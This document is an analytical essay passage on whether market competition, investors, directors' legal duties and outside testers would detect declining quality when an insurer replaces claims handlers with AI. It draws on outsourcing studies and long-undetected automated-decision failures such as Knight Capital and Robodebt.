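Even if the insurer's metrics, audits and reviewers all fail, people outside the firm might correct the problem. An insurer that decides claims badly should lose customers to insurers that decide them well, and it will then have to improve or shrink. This can happen without its directors understanding claims handling or learning that the AI was to blame. This is the most serious objection to the critics' argument because, if it holds, poor work can't last even if their first four premises are true.

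Falling sales could prompt managers to look for the cause, or business could move to better firms while managers at the worse one still don't understand why. Both outcomes require customers to leave first.

### Groceries and insurance

Suppose the share of wrong orders at a grocery delivery service also rises from 4 to 6 percent. Its customers order every week, notice at once if the milk is missing, and can switch by opening another app. If customers leave after two bad orders in ten, about 6 percent will leave over ten weeks at the old error rate and about 12 percent at the new one. Errors rise by half but departures double, so the managers would probably know within a few months that something was wrong.

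The insurer's customers have far less evidence to judge it by. Suppose it has a million policyholders, and one in twenty claims in a given year. Each year 100,000 leave, mostly over price. The AI wrongly refuses the claims of a thousand more families a year. If half of them realise this and leave, departures rise from 100,000 to 100,500, which no manager would notice. The families also have little idea where to go, since a friend who is happy with another insurer has probably not claimed for years.

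Departures are even less informative if rivals have made the same change. If two insurers buy the same AI, each may lose 500 angry families a year to the other, and neither's sales will fall. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) described this possibility. If a rival had kept its claims handlers, the families could at least switch to a better service.

Customers can also compare premiums much more easily than claim decisions. An insurer that saves on salaries can charge less, and its lower prices may attract more customers than its refused claims drive away. Some people would choose the cheaper insurer even if they knew its error rate. But when customers can't find it out, competition can favour the insurer that cuts quality.

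### Bad products that keep selling

Luu, a software engineer, thinks a company can survive with a major inefficiency. Luu often hears the objection that somebody would have outcompeted such a company, but thinks this wrongly applies an idea about share prices to products. Anyone who spots an underpriced share can buy it, and this buying pushes the price up. Someone who notices that a popular product is bad usually has no similar way to profit, because they would have to build a better product and then sell it to people who can't tell the difference.

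One of Luu's examples comes from Wave, where Luu worked. The company bought a leading product for copying data between database systems, and the product lost, duplicated and corrupted data. Its design relied on rereading a log of changes that the source system deletes after use, so it could never have worked properly. Copying everything again could take days. The vendor still had many customers and stressed the product's reliability on its website.

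These stories come from one engineer, so they can't show how common the problem is. In some of them, the company fixed what was wrong. Amazon, for example, once used couriers who marked parcels as delivered days before delivering them. The company clearly knew, because its support staff had a script telling customers to wait three days, and it eventually solved the problem, largely by employing its own drivers.

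Luu also explains why lost sales are a poor guide to what is wrong. The programmer Fabian Giesen told Luu about potential customers who said they would buy his company's software if it had a certain feature. When the company added it, they often asked for another. They had some other reason for not buying and were being polite.

Broader evidence suggests that weak firms can survive. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five. Such wide gaps would be surprising if competition quickly removed inefficient firms.

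Productivity gaps between plants narrow over time. A plant that is 10 percent more productive than average is typically 6 to 8 percent above average a year later. At that pace, half of its lead disappears in about one and a half to three years, although errors in the data probably make the gaps look more temporary than they are. Syverson also finds that more productive firms are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Competition therefore works, but slowly enough that a bad firm can last for years.

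Weak competition only partly explains differences in management quality. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed management practices at 32,000 American factories. Competition was one of four factors associated with better management, but 40 percent of the variation was between factories in the same firm, whose managers could presumably have copied one another.

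These studies measure productivity, which can rise while quality falls. Economists usually measure a plant's output by its revenue. By that standard, an insurer that collected the same premiums with 55 fewer claims handlers would look more productive even if it made worse decisions on claims.

### Companies that could have copied eBay

Competitors can also learn from each other's mistakes. eBay's discovery that ads on its own name were nearly worthless gave other companies an unusually good chance to do so. Harvard Business Review reported it in March 2013, the BBC and The Economist followed, and eBay stopped buying these ads, on which it had been spending more than $50 million a year.

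Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, used bidding records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to see how other companies reacted to the news about eBay. They compared 395 companies that, like eBay, rarely had a rival advertising on searches for their name with 145 companies that usually did. The second group had good reason to keep advertising, because a rival's ad at the top of the page takes about 18 percentage points of the clicks. Before the news, the frequency of advertising was rising at nearly the same rate in both groups. Afterwards, about 11 percent of the companies in eBay's position stopped advertising on searches for their own name, relative to the comparison group, and the full reaction took about a year.

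The others could have tested their own ads by pausing them. A test would appear in the records as a sudden change in how often a company advertised, and Rao and Simonov found no increase in such changes. About 72 percent of the 395 companies had made at least one such change during the period, for whatever reason, so they already had data to estimate what their ads achieved. Companies whose data showed almost no benefit were just as likely to keep advertising as those whose data showed a large one.

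Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers may have had reasons not to test the ads shown on searches for their own company's name. In their example, a click costs 6 cents on those searches and 80 cents on others. If a fifth of the searches in a report are for the company's name, the average cost per click falls from 80 cents to 32, and the whole advertising budget looks well spent. A manager who tested the cheap ads might also have to admit to years of waste.

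Some companies had better reasons to keep advertising. For 31 percent of brands, rivals became at least ten percentage points more likely to advertise when the brand stopped, and companies facing this threat reacted less to the news. Many also had little to save by stopping. At 6 cents a click, the median company in the data would have spent only about $3,000 a year on Bing ads for its own name, though Google ads would have cost it more. The study is therefore weaker evidence about expensive mistakes, such as an AI that misjudges thousands of claims. However, better-known companies, which probably had more to save, didn't react more strongly than the rest.

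### What investors see

Investors can read the insurer's accounts, but these show the saving on salaries long before the costs of bad decisions. Wrong refusals even improve the accounts at first, since a thousand extra refusals at $10,000 a claim would reduce the first year's payouts by $10 million. The financial auditor checks whether the firm recorded its payouts correctly, but doesn't reopen files to see whether it should have paid more.

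Managers' statements give investors little to check. CIO Dive reports on a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of executives' earnings calls with investors. About 95 percent of the discussions of AI and productivity were about future gains, compared with 75 percent of other discussions of productivity.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 American public companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024. It compared what executives said on earnings calls about building AI in-house with the share of employees whose résumés described AI work. Companies that talked more about AI didn't go on to employ more people to work on it, even two years later. Their shares still rose around the time of the call, but over the next 180 trading days, almost nine months, investors marked down the companies that had talked about AI without hiring for it. AI-focused funds also tended to hold companies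 that employed more AI staff.

This suggests that investors correct false impressions, but with a delay. The evidence they needed here was unusually easy to find because people's job descriptions are online, whereas nobody outside the insurer can look up its claim files. Li also left out talk about AI bought from other companies, and the insurer bought its AI. The study shows only whether companies invested in AI, not whether the AI worked well.

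### Share prices after AI layoffs

More companies now say they are cutting jobs because of AI. According to HR Dive (2026), employers cited AI for 40 percent of the job cuts announced in the United States in one month of spring 2026, up from 7 percent in January. Some employers may have had other reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have incentives both to exaggerate and to understate AI's role.

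Business news sites took falling share prices as a sign that investors disapprove. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By mid-May, 13 were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25 percent on average. That average excludes the ten companies whose shares hadn't fallen. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about a one in three chance of 13 or more falling. The count would be stronger evidence if it compared each company with others in its industry over the same months.

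The business researcher Mark Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma writes that the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero. Some companies' share prices jumped, such as that of the payments company Block.

A reaction near zero could mean investors expect the hidden costs to cancel out the savings, as Ma believes. It could also mean they had already expected the layoffs, or took the announcement as a sign of weak sales. Share prices are a poor measure of quality because they depend on expected profit. If investors thought the insurer's customers would never notice the wrong refusals, its shares should rise.

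Ma's team also analyzed millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and companies whose employees felt worse about AI were less productive. Ma concludes that fear of losing their jobs makes employees use AI less effectively. Employees might also dislike AI most where it works badly. In that case, an investor could learn something about the insurer's AI from its reviewers' anonymous complaints, although 55 former handlers would be writing reviews too, and their anger could make the AI look worse than it is.

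### False claims about AI

US authorities have punished several companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its drive-through ordering system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders still needed a person.

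These cases concerned whether the AI did what the company said, which investigators can establish from records. The insurer's directors could truthfully announce that an AI now decides its claims without saying how well it decides them. To win a securities fraud suit, shareholders generally have to show that managers knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. They would therefore struggle to win against directors who say that quality has held up and sincerely believe it.

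The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires a company to have reasonable evidence for an advertising claim before making it, and doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the robot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC also acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when the tool was 53 percent accurate in independent tests. The insurer's vendor would therefore need test results before advertising its AI as being as accurate as an experienced handler, but it would need no evidence about accuracy if it advertised only speed.

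### What directors have to monitor

Shareholders rely on the board of directors to watch the managers. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware court decision, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, not just poor oversight, and most of these lawsuits fail.

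*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks central to the business. Food safety is clearly one of those risks for a company that makes only ice cream.

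A board that received no reports on whether its AI followed insurance law would be taking a legal risk. But the insurer's directors could probably meet the standard with a quarterly report on complaints and compliance, even if it left out how many refusals were wrong. Courts have been reluctant to apply *Caremark* to ordinary business risks, such as losing customers through poor service. And shareholders usually sue after a disaster, so the duty puts less pressure on a board whose company is getting worse gradually.

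### Private equity and nursing homes

Owners can also profit while quality falls. Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened to patients when such firms bought American nursing homes. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes, of which private equity firms acquired 1,674, and 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people.

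The researchers first compared changes in death rates at the acquired homes with changes at other homes over the same years. The share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by only about 2 percent relative to the average. But the acquired homes had started to take healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care.

To get around this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home near where they live. They calculated how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to any other. Patients who lived relatively closer were more likely to go to one but were otherwise very similar to the rest. This comparison gave a much larger effect. Going to a private equity home raised the death rate by about two percentage points, or 11 percent of the average, which implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

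Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3 percent less time per patient after a buyout. The nursing homes' official quality ratings also fell, but earlier research had found that families respond weakly or not at all to these ratings. The government provides about three-quarters of a typical home's revenue, so a home can stay in business even if few families think highly of it.

The estimate assumes that distance affects patients' survival only through their choice of home, an assumption nobody can fully test. Private equity firms also didn't buy homes at random. The gain to owners is inferred, because the homes' reported net income didn't change. Fees to the owners, rents on buildings that the homes had sold, and interest payments did rise, and these are common ways for private equity firms to make money. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which nurse staffing improved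 after buyouts in competitive markets and got worse where there was little competition. That supports the objection that competition protects quality, at least where families have several homes to choose from.

A single home's manager could hardly have detected the extra deaths. By the formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise in the death rate from 18 to 20 percent takes about 6,000 patients before the buyout and another 6,000 after it, but the study has about 340 patients per home for the whole period. The owners presumably knew how many nursing assistants they employed, but they could have cut staff without learning how the cuts affected patients.

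### People who profit from finding faults

Some outsiders do earn money by exposing poor quality. Short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. This lets someone who discovers a bad product profit from the discovery, an opportunity that Luu says is usually missing. In 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research reported that the truck maker Nikola had made a promotional video by letting a truck roll down a hill, and Nikola's shares fell sharply.

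A moderate decline may be too small to interest short sellers. In the earlier example, the AI eventually cost the insurer $2.6 million a year. If investors value the insurer at ten times its annual profit, that loss lowers its value by $26 million, or 2.6 percent for a $1 billion company. Few short sellers would spend months investigating for that. A loss ten times as large would be worth their time, but the insurer's own accountants would probably notice it too.

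Independent testers can inform both customers and investors. In Luu's account, one engineer, Kyle Kingsbury, made database companies take correctness seriously by publishing tests of their products, but this took years of long hours at below-market pay and drew attacks from vendors. Companies may improve only what the tests measure. Luu writes that most carmakers design for the official crash tests and little beyond them, while Volvo, which tried to do more, struggled as a business. American insurance regulators publish each insurer's complaints relative to its size. These figures would help if the families knew that their refusals were wrong.

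Warranty costs are harder for investors to miss because the company has to pay and report them. Ford's shareholders, for example, can see how much the company spends on repairing faulty cars. This works because drivers can tell when a car has broken down and know who must fix it. If the insurer's vendor had to pay for every refusal that a court overturned, its accounts would also show the cost of poor decisions, but only for the few families who went to court.

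## What outsourcing shows

Outsourcing is the closest older parallel to replacing staff with AI, and governments and companies have done it for decades. If the insurer had sent its 50,000 claims to a contractor in another city instead of to an AI, the directors would still see the saving on salaries, receive much the same monthly report, and no longer meet the people who decide the claims. Most of the good evidence on the quality of outsourced work comes from public services, because governments record deaths, infections and reoffending, while few companies publish their contractors' mistakes.

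### Cleaning in English hospitals

In 1983 the British government told hospitals to put cleaning out to tender, hoping for "the maximum possible savings". By the 1990s critics were linking contractors to the spread of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. They suspected that contractors employed too few cleaners and treated them badly, but much of their evidence was anecdotal.

Hospital managers had some reason to think cutting back on cleaning was harmless. *Hospital cleaning*, a history of the subject, describes how managers at a Scottish hospital tried in the 1990s to clean the areas next to wards less often. A later review found little or no robust evidence that routine cleaning did more than make a hospital look nice.

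*Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti et al., 2017) compared 126 English hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, from 2010 to 2014. It matched trusts that used contractors with similar trusts that employed their own cleaners. The trusts with contractors had 1.34 MRSA bloodstream infections per 100,000 bed-days, 28 percent more than the 1.05 at the others. (A bed-day is one patient in a bed for one day.) Contractors cost less, before counting the cost of treating extra infections.

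Patients saw a much smaller difference. Before any adjustment, 57.6 percent of patients at trusts with contractors rated the cleanliness of their rooms as excellent, compared with 59.7 percent at the other trusts.

The best test would have compared the same trusts before and after they switched, but too few did so during those years. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. If trusts with older buildings were more likely to use contractors, for example, some of the extra infections might have come from the buildings.

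Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019), in *Cheap and Dirty*, reached the same conclusion with data on 130 trusts. Contractors were cheaper, patients rated their wards and bathrooms as less clean, and MRSA was more common. The method adjusts for lasting differences between trusts, which partly addresses the objection about buildings. But the estimates depend mainly on trusts that switched to or from contractors, and few did. The two studies also cover nearly the same hospitals in the same years, so this one adds less support than a study of another country would. Outsourcing probably raised infections, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

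### Ninety years of data for one hospital

The managers of a single trust would have had trouble detecting this from their own infection counts. At the two rates above, a trust with 250,000 bed-days a year would have about 2.6 infections a year with its own cleaners and 3.4 with a contractor's. Such small numbers vary so much by chance that the count in the contractor's first year would be no higher than the year before almost half the time.

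Telling these two rates apart takes about 22 million bed-days under each arrangement, by the earlier formula for comparing two proportions. The trust would need about 90 years with its own cleaners and another 90 with the contractor to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five years of each, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be to about 2.6 infections per 100,000 bed-days, nearly two and a half times the original rate. Even this is optimistic, because MRSA passes between patients and infections therefore tend to occur in clusters.

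Patient surveys would not have helped much. If the trust surveys 850 patients, the margin of error on the share who say "excellent" is about 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between the two kinds of trust was only 2.1 points. To detect a gap that small, the trust would need to survey about 8,600 patients before the change and as many after it, roughly ten times the sample each time.

A manager could therefore have studied the infection count and the survey every year without getting good evidence of a problem. Researchers could find one by pooling the reports that English hospitals have to submit on these infections. Together, 126 trusts of this size would have more than 30 million bed-days a year. The critics of the 1990s had suspected a decline but couldn't show it, and the two studies appeared more than 30 years after the government told hospitals to seek tenders.

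### Faster ambulances and more deaths

In Stockholm, both private firms and a public company run ambulances. The county could fine them if crews were slow to set off, and it monitored how long crews took to reach patients, but no fine depended on patients' health outcomes.

*The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compares patients who called an ambulance from the same block, about 190 by 140 metres, and got a publicly or privately owned one largely by chance. Patients can't choose their ambulance, and dispatchers send one based on distance and availability, regardless of who owns it. The data cover more than a million dispatches between 2009 and 2016.

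Private ambulances set off 8 seconds sooner than public ones and reached the patient 61 seconds sooner. They cost the county €94 an hour, compared with €117 for public ambulances. But patients who got a private ambulance were 0.42 percentage points more likely to die within three years (the average death rate was 31 percent). That amounts to about 420 extra deaths for each year of service.

The crews' decisions suggest why. Private crews used vague diagnoses such as "general other" more often, identified fewer cases of heart and circulatory disease, and left 32 percent more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that a hospital would have admitted about a third of these extra patients. They trace the problem to the firms saving money on staff through longer hours, more temporary workers and less training, although some of the evidence for this comes from newspapers and unions. Even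 on their most conservative assumptions, the lost health was worth about €10 million a year, more than the €6.2 million the county saved.

The county's own figures would have made the private firms look better. The firms responded faster, and a simple comparison of death rates would also have favored them because their patients were more than a year younger on average. Detecting a 0.42-point rise in the death rate takes about 190,000 patients in each group. An average ambulance answered about 3,000 calls a year, so no crew could have detected the rise from its own patients.

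### Contracts under which quality held or improved

Outsourcing doesn't always make cleaning worse. *The Determinants of Price and Quality in Competitively Tendered Contracts* (Domberger, Hall and Li, 1995) examined 61 cleaning contracts and found that competition cut the price significantly while quality stayed the same or improved. Whether the cleaners were public or private made almost no difference. *An Ordered‐Probit Analysis of Price and Performance in Competitively Tendered Contracts* (Domberger and Li, 1995) found the same result with a different statistical method.

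The terms of a contract can matter more than the decision to outsource. *Quality of Outsourced Services, Rent-Seeking and Contract Design* (Beuve and Chever, 2014) followed 102 public cleaning contracts over four years. Buyers' ability to enforce quality depended heavily on how they had written the contract, and better quality didn't come with higher prices.

Swedish elderly care is a more surprising case, because private provision lowered death rates even though the contracts didn't cover them. About a third of Sweden's municipalities brought in private providers between 1990 and 2009. In *Privatization and Quality*, Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2014) measured how death rates changed among people aged 70 and over, relative to people in their sixties in the same municipality, and compared these changes with those in municipalities that kept all care public. Death rates fell by 1.7 percent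 as a result of opening care to private providers. They calculate that this is equivalent to about four more weeks of life for somebody entering a nursing home with two years to live. The cost per resident also fell by 1.7 percent, although total spending didn't fall.

Bergman and colleagues think the contracts left out death rates mainly because the figures for a single home are too noisy. Officials who bought the care would therefore have had as much trouble seeing this improvement as hospital managers had seeing the extra infections. The result calls for some caution because it combines the effect of private ownership with that of more competition. It is also an average over everyone aged 70 and over, many of whom never entered a nursing home, so the effect on residents must have been larger than 1.7 percent.

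### Prisons, job centres and call centres

Private prisons have a long record, but researchers still disagree about their quality. The US Department of Justice Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) compared 14 private prisons holding federal inmates with 14 public ones. Per inmate, the private prisons did worse in six of eight categories, and their guards confiscated eight times as many mobile phones.

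GEO Group, one of the contractors, called this comparison unfair because the prisons were dissimilar. GEO has an interest in saying so, but the inspectors also acknowledged that they couldn't account for all the effects of location and the mix of inmates. A high count of confiscated phones may also mean that guards search harder.

The review has stronger evidence on what the government's monitors failed to check. Their checklist didn't cover whether new inmates had received a medical examination or a tuberculosis test, or how many guards were on duty. At one Texas prison, the officials responsible for the contract chose to save money by not requiring a minimum number of staff for the first two years. The government introduced a minimum for guards only after a riot.

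Volokh (2002) reviewed earlier research and found that none of the more rigorous studies rated private prisons as worse on average. Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019), in *Outsourcing Public Services*, reviewed five studies, most of them more recent, and thought the evidence favoured public prisons, though they considered none of the five methodologically strong. Comparing prisons is difficult partly because it requires deciding what makes a prison good. Volokh asks whether a prison with fewer assaults but more escapes is better or worse.

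Costs can be misleading too. The economist Anita Mukherjee studied Mississippi, where private prisons charged about 10 percent less per inmate per day. In the American Economic Association interview *American capitalism and incarceration* (2021), she explains that inmates sent to private prisons served about 90 days longer, which wiped out roughly half of the saving. An official who looked only at the daily fee would therefore have thought the saving was about twice as large as it was. Guards in the private prisons recorded nearly twice as many rule violations, which delayed release. Mukherjee suspects that high turnover left inexperienced guards in charge. The inmates were no less likely to reoffend afterwards.

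The most reliable studies are of job placement, because several governments randomly assigned unemployed people to public or private agencies. Andersson and colleagues report that in five such experiments the private agencies either cost more and did worse, or did no better. In France, intensive counselling had twice the effect when the public employment service provided it as when private agencies did. The contract paid private agencies a fairly large fee for each person they enrolled, so they could profit by enrolling many people and concentrating on those who were easiest to place. The French government could detect the difference because it had a comparison group and finding a job is easy to record.

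Callers know right away whether a call centre has solved their problem, so a decline in service is easier to detect. The University Record's *Offshoring* describes a study of 150 North American firms and business units from 1998 to 2006 that measured customer satisfaction with an independent index. Satisfaction fell by similar amounts whether firms sent customer service abroad or to a contractor at home, which suggests that distance was not the main cause. *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the study, discusses why firms kept moving customer service abroad despite short-term risks to satisfaction. Managers with access to satisfaction surveys may well have known about the decline and accepted it.

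### What separates good outcomes from bad ones

| Service | What the buyer paid for or could easily check | Result on that measure | Result on what was harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospital cleaning | Visible cleanliness | Slightly worse | More infections |
| Stockholm ambulances | Response times | Better | More deaths |
| French job placement | People enrolled | Many enrolled | Smaller effect on finding work |
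| Swedish elderly care | Services named in the contract | Not studied | Fewer deaths |

Andersson and colleagues sorted services by how hard it is to write their quality into a contract. Rubbish collection is the easiest, because anyone can see whether the bins are empty. Outsourcing it has mostly saved money without making the service worse. Results were more mixed for job placement, prisons and youth detention. This fits the model by Hart and colleagues, which predicts that contractors will cut costs too deeply where contracts can't protect quality.

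The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Andersson and colleagues count cleaning among the easy services because an inspector can look at the floor, but no inspector can see how many patients a dirty ward will infect. Work that is easy to specify can still have effects that are hard to trace. Elderly care, by contrast, improved even though much of its quality is hard to put in a contract.

Competition may explain some of this. In the two job-placement studies where people could choose among private agencies, outsourcing did at least as well as public provision, but patients don't choose which ambulance company comes for them. Where the savings come from probably matters too. A rubbish company can plan shorter routes and still empty every bin, but the ambulance firms spent less on the staff who had to recognise a heart attack.

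Better procurement might have helped in Stockholm. IFN's *Procure Better* describes a research project that is using a change in the county's tendering to test whether stricter requirements and more expertise can overcome the problem, or whether some services are unsuitable for outsourcing.

The published evidence may make outsourcing look safer than it is. Andersson and colleagues note that several studies of services with contracting problems, where contractors have the most room to cut corners, have no data on quality.

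### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

The ambulance firms probably lost quality because their staff were tired, temporary and poorly trained, problems an AI model doesn't have. The AI's vendor may still have reasons to lower quality, but an insurer that ran the AI itself would have no contractor whose profit depended on doing so. A contractor also usually hires from the same labour market as the buyer, which limits how much better or worse its work is likely to be than the buyer's. An AI could be far better or far worse than the handlers it replaces, and large differences are easier to detect.

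AI is also easier to test than a cleaning contractor. A hospital can't have a contractor redo last year's cleaning, but the insurer can give its AI last year's claims and compare its decisions with the handlers'. Somebody would have to examine the disagreements, because the handlers made mistakes too. Cleaners would each make different mistakes on different days, but if the AI consistently misreads one clause in the policy, a few well-chosen test claims could expose an error that affects thousands of families.

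That same consistency makes comparisons between firms less useful. Researchers could study English hospitals because some used contractors and others didn't, and Stockholm because it kept public ambulances. If every insurer bought the same AI in the same year, they would all make the same errors, and none would stand out. Andersson and colleagues add that a buyer that keeps some work in-house can take over if a contractor fails, and keeps the practical knowledge it needs to buy well. The insurer lost much of that ability and knowledge when it dismissed most of its handlers.

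AI systems also change faster than outsourcing contracts. The Stockholm contracts ran for five years, so researchers could pool eight years of dispatches from much the same kind of service. An insurer's vendor might replace its model several times in eight years. A study that needed that many years of claims would then mostly describe models the insurer no longer used.

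## How long faulty automated decisions went uncorrected

Companies and governments let software make decisions long before generative AI, and some of that software made mistakes for years. Courts and public inquiries have since read the emails of the people in charge, so there is a far better record of what those people knew, and when, than for most businesses.

A natural hypothesis is that operators detect faults sooner when the faults cost them money. They would then find such faults within minutes or months, while faults that cost outsiders money, or earn the operator money, would last for years.

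| System | How the fault worked | Wrong decisions | First to have evidence | Who bore the loss | Detection lag | What forced acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, share trading | Old code kept sending orders that customers had not placed | Over 4 million trades while filling 212 orders | Knight's staff, in automated emails before the market opened | Knight | 45 minutes | Trading losses |
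| Zillow Offers, house buying | Software offered more than houses would resell for | Number unknown | Zillow, from its own resales | Zillow | Several months | Losses on unsold houses |
| MiDAS, Michigan unemployment fraud | Software treated mismatched records and unanswered questions as fraud | About 34,000 fully automatic findings | People accused of fraud | Unemployed people | 22 months until automatic findings stopped | Lawsuits and public criticism |
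| Epic sepsis predictor | Weak at telling which patients had sepsis | 1,709 missed cases at one hospital | Hospital researchers | Patients, and staff answering false alarms | At least two and a half years | A published outside test |
| Robodebt, Australian benefits | Yearly pay spread evenly over fortnights | Unlawful debts against about 433,000 people | Officials, before the launch | Benefit recipients, later taxpayers | Over four years | Court cases and government legal advice |
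| Horizon, Post Office accounts | Bugs created false shortfalls | Number unknown; about 1,000 wrongful convictions | Some Fujitsu employees, before the launch | Subpostmasters, later taxpayers | About 20 years | A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters |

These cases are known because somebody exposed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures go undetected. They may also make the typical lag look shorter than it is. If half of all faults were found within a year and the other half were never found, every known case would have a lag of under a year.

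### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody else checked the work.

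The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code activated Power Peg instead. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. But Knight had moved the part of the program that counted those shares in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so the server kept trading after it had filled an order.

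Knight Capital's faulty router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued it within days, and a competitor took it over the next year.

From about 8 a.m. that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

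Once trading began, people at the firm noticed the problem quickly but misunderstood its cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The firm had the shortest lag of the six, but it was no better than the others at interpreting warnings. Its error was easier to notice because it appeared at once as billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had meant to buy or sell.

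### Four years of Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax office records show pay by the year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Robodebt, a system for recovering overpaid benefits, spread a person's yearly pay evenly over every fortnight and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. People who did not show this were billed.

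A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The system would average the year's pay of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and infer A$13,000 of undeclared income during the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system would bill the student A$6,500, even though the student owed nothing.

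Officials could have foreseen this, and some did. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, reported on the scheme in 2023. A summary of its report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a test from 2014, the year before the launch. The Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had worked out by hand. The two methods gave different amounts in just over 95 percent of cases. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, but the department had a direct comparison of the new method with the old one, which the hypothetical insurer lacks.

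In November 2014 lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the royal commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Social Services sent Human Services its objections. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its brief to the minister, and the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March included an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change.

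A pilot in May and June 2015 covered 2,600 people, about 60 percent of whom never replied. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but according to a November 2015 email, it would not be sent to her. The royal commission could not establish whether she learned the results some other way.

#### A reassuring figure

When newspapers began to report false debts in late 2016, the department cited its own figure that about 80 percent of the first letters it had sent between July and December had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 percent an error rate, which the department denied.

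The figure couldn't measure accuracy, because the system could record a debt for someone just because they didn't reply. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people don't reply, as in the pilot, and that all of them get a bill. If half of the other 40 prove that they owe nothing, 80 percent of the letters end in a debt, whether or not any of the 60 who didn't reply owe money.

#### Checks that failed after 2017

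In the royal commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. Only 220,439 of about 1.15 million reviews came before then, according to the Australian Government's response to the commission. Roughly four in five reviews came after the scheme's faults had been in the national news.

Several checks could have stopped the scheme. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The royal commission found that the permanent head had the work stopped for fear that the Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. The department also hired the consultants PwC, who nearly finished a critical report, but the department never accepted it. In March a tribunal ruled that averaging wasn't enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, and kept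 using averaging on everyone else.

Officials misled the Ombudsman, and his investigation did the scheme more good than harm. Social Services left the 2014 legal advice out of its first reply to him and supplied a newer opinion that reached the opposite conclusion. When he asked again, it sent both, with an explanation that the royal commission found dishonest. His report in April 2017 concluded that the system complied with the law, and both departments quoted it to their critics for years afterwards as evidence in the scheme's favour.

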